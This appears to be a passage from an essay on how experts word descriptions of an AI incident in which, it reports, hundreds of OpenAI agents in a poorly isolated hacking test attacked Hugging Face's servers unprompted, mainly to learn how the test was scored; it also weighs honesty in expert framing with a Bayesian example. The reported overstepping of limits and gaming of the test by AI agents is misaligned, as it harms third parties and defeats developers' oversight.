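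CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) told readers that a model OpenAI was testing "went rogue and hacked the firm Hugging Face on its own". Rewritten by this method, the sentence might be:

> OpenAI ran a test without properly isolating its probabilistic, unverified software manipulators, whose output included commands that gave access to Hugging Face's servers.

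The new version has the advantage of naming OpenAI as the one that acted and identifying something OpenAI could fix. It also drops "rogue", which suggests a loyal machine that rebelled.

But the reader can no longer tell that nobody asked for the attack. The sentence would be equally true if OpenAI had ordered it, or if a single program had entered the servers by accident. It also omits that the agents cooperated and why they chose Hugging Face.

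Replacing "goal" with "success condition" would still leave out why the agents broke in. "Success condition" refers to what the developers set up, and OpenAI's was a correct answer, which the agents could already produce. The agents were trying to satisfy a stricter condition that existed only in their reasoning.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with the research for Patel's essay, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without human terms. It isn't hard to use fewer of them, though:

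> OpenAI failed to isolate AI agents during a hacking test. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face without being told to, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

This version keeps Bender and Inie's main improvement, which is putting OpenAI's failure first. It mentions a goal, but no feelings, deaths or civilizations.

### May an expert choose words for their effects?

People on both sides of this dispute defend their choice of words partly by its likely effects. Matthew Kenney, to whom Shevlin was replying, wrote that people avoid human terms because such terms shift blame from the company to "some abstract entity". Roon conceded that picturing "guys living in computers" is a flawed abstraction, but thought it would prepare people better for the future. In This Week in Startups' *Are AI Agents forming "civilizations" or is this just a psy op?* (2026), the host Jason Calacanis said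 Patel's framing was deliberate public relations and so inflammatory that someone might attack a data center. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected companies to use the essay in a campaign against open-source AI.

An expert choosing among several accurate descriptions may reasonably consider their effects, and she deceives nobody by preferring the one that reminds people of OpenAI's role. But she does deceive people if she thinks the agents had a goal and says "it's only autocomplete" to keep the blame on the company. She can only guess whether this will work, since descriptions of AI have often failed to produce the effects people expected. The harm is more certain, because her listeners lose information they may need, for instance when deciding whether to give an agent access to their employer's files.

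She also risks being found out, especially when experts discuss these choices in public posts. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a system pursues a goal of its own. An honest but fallible expert says "it has no goals" 90% of the time when that is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Hearing her say so lowers the listener's estimate to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

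If the listener learns that the expert would say it for its effect 90% of the time, whether or not it is true, the listener's estimate stays at 50%. The statement is then worthless as evidence, even when it is true. The listener may also start to doubt other experts, though how far that doubt would spread is unknown.

Experts can avoid most of this by being open about their reasons. Kenney explained why he avoids human terms and added that OpenAI had built a system that hacked Hugging Face, so a reader can disagree with his wording without being misled about what happened.

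Choosing a description is hardest when an accurate one could do harm. Calacanis's fear of violence is a good reason to drop "civilization", which the evidence doesn't support anyway, but not to play down the fact that hundreds of agents attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge. That fact is alarming even when described without human terms, and if people later learned that experts had softened it, they would have good reason to doubt the next reassurance.
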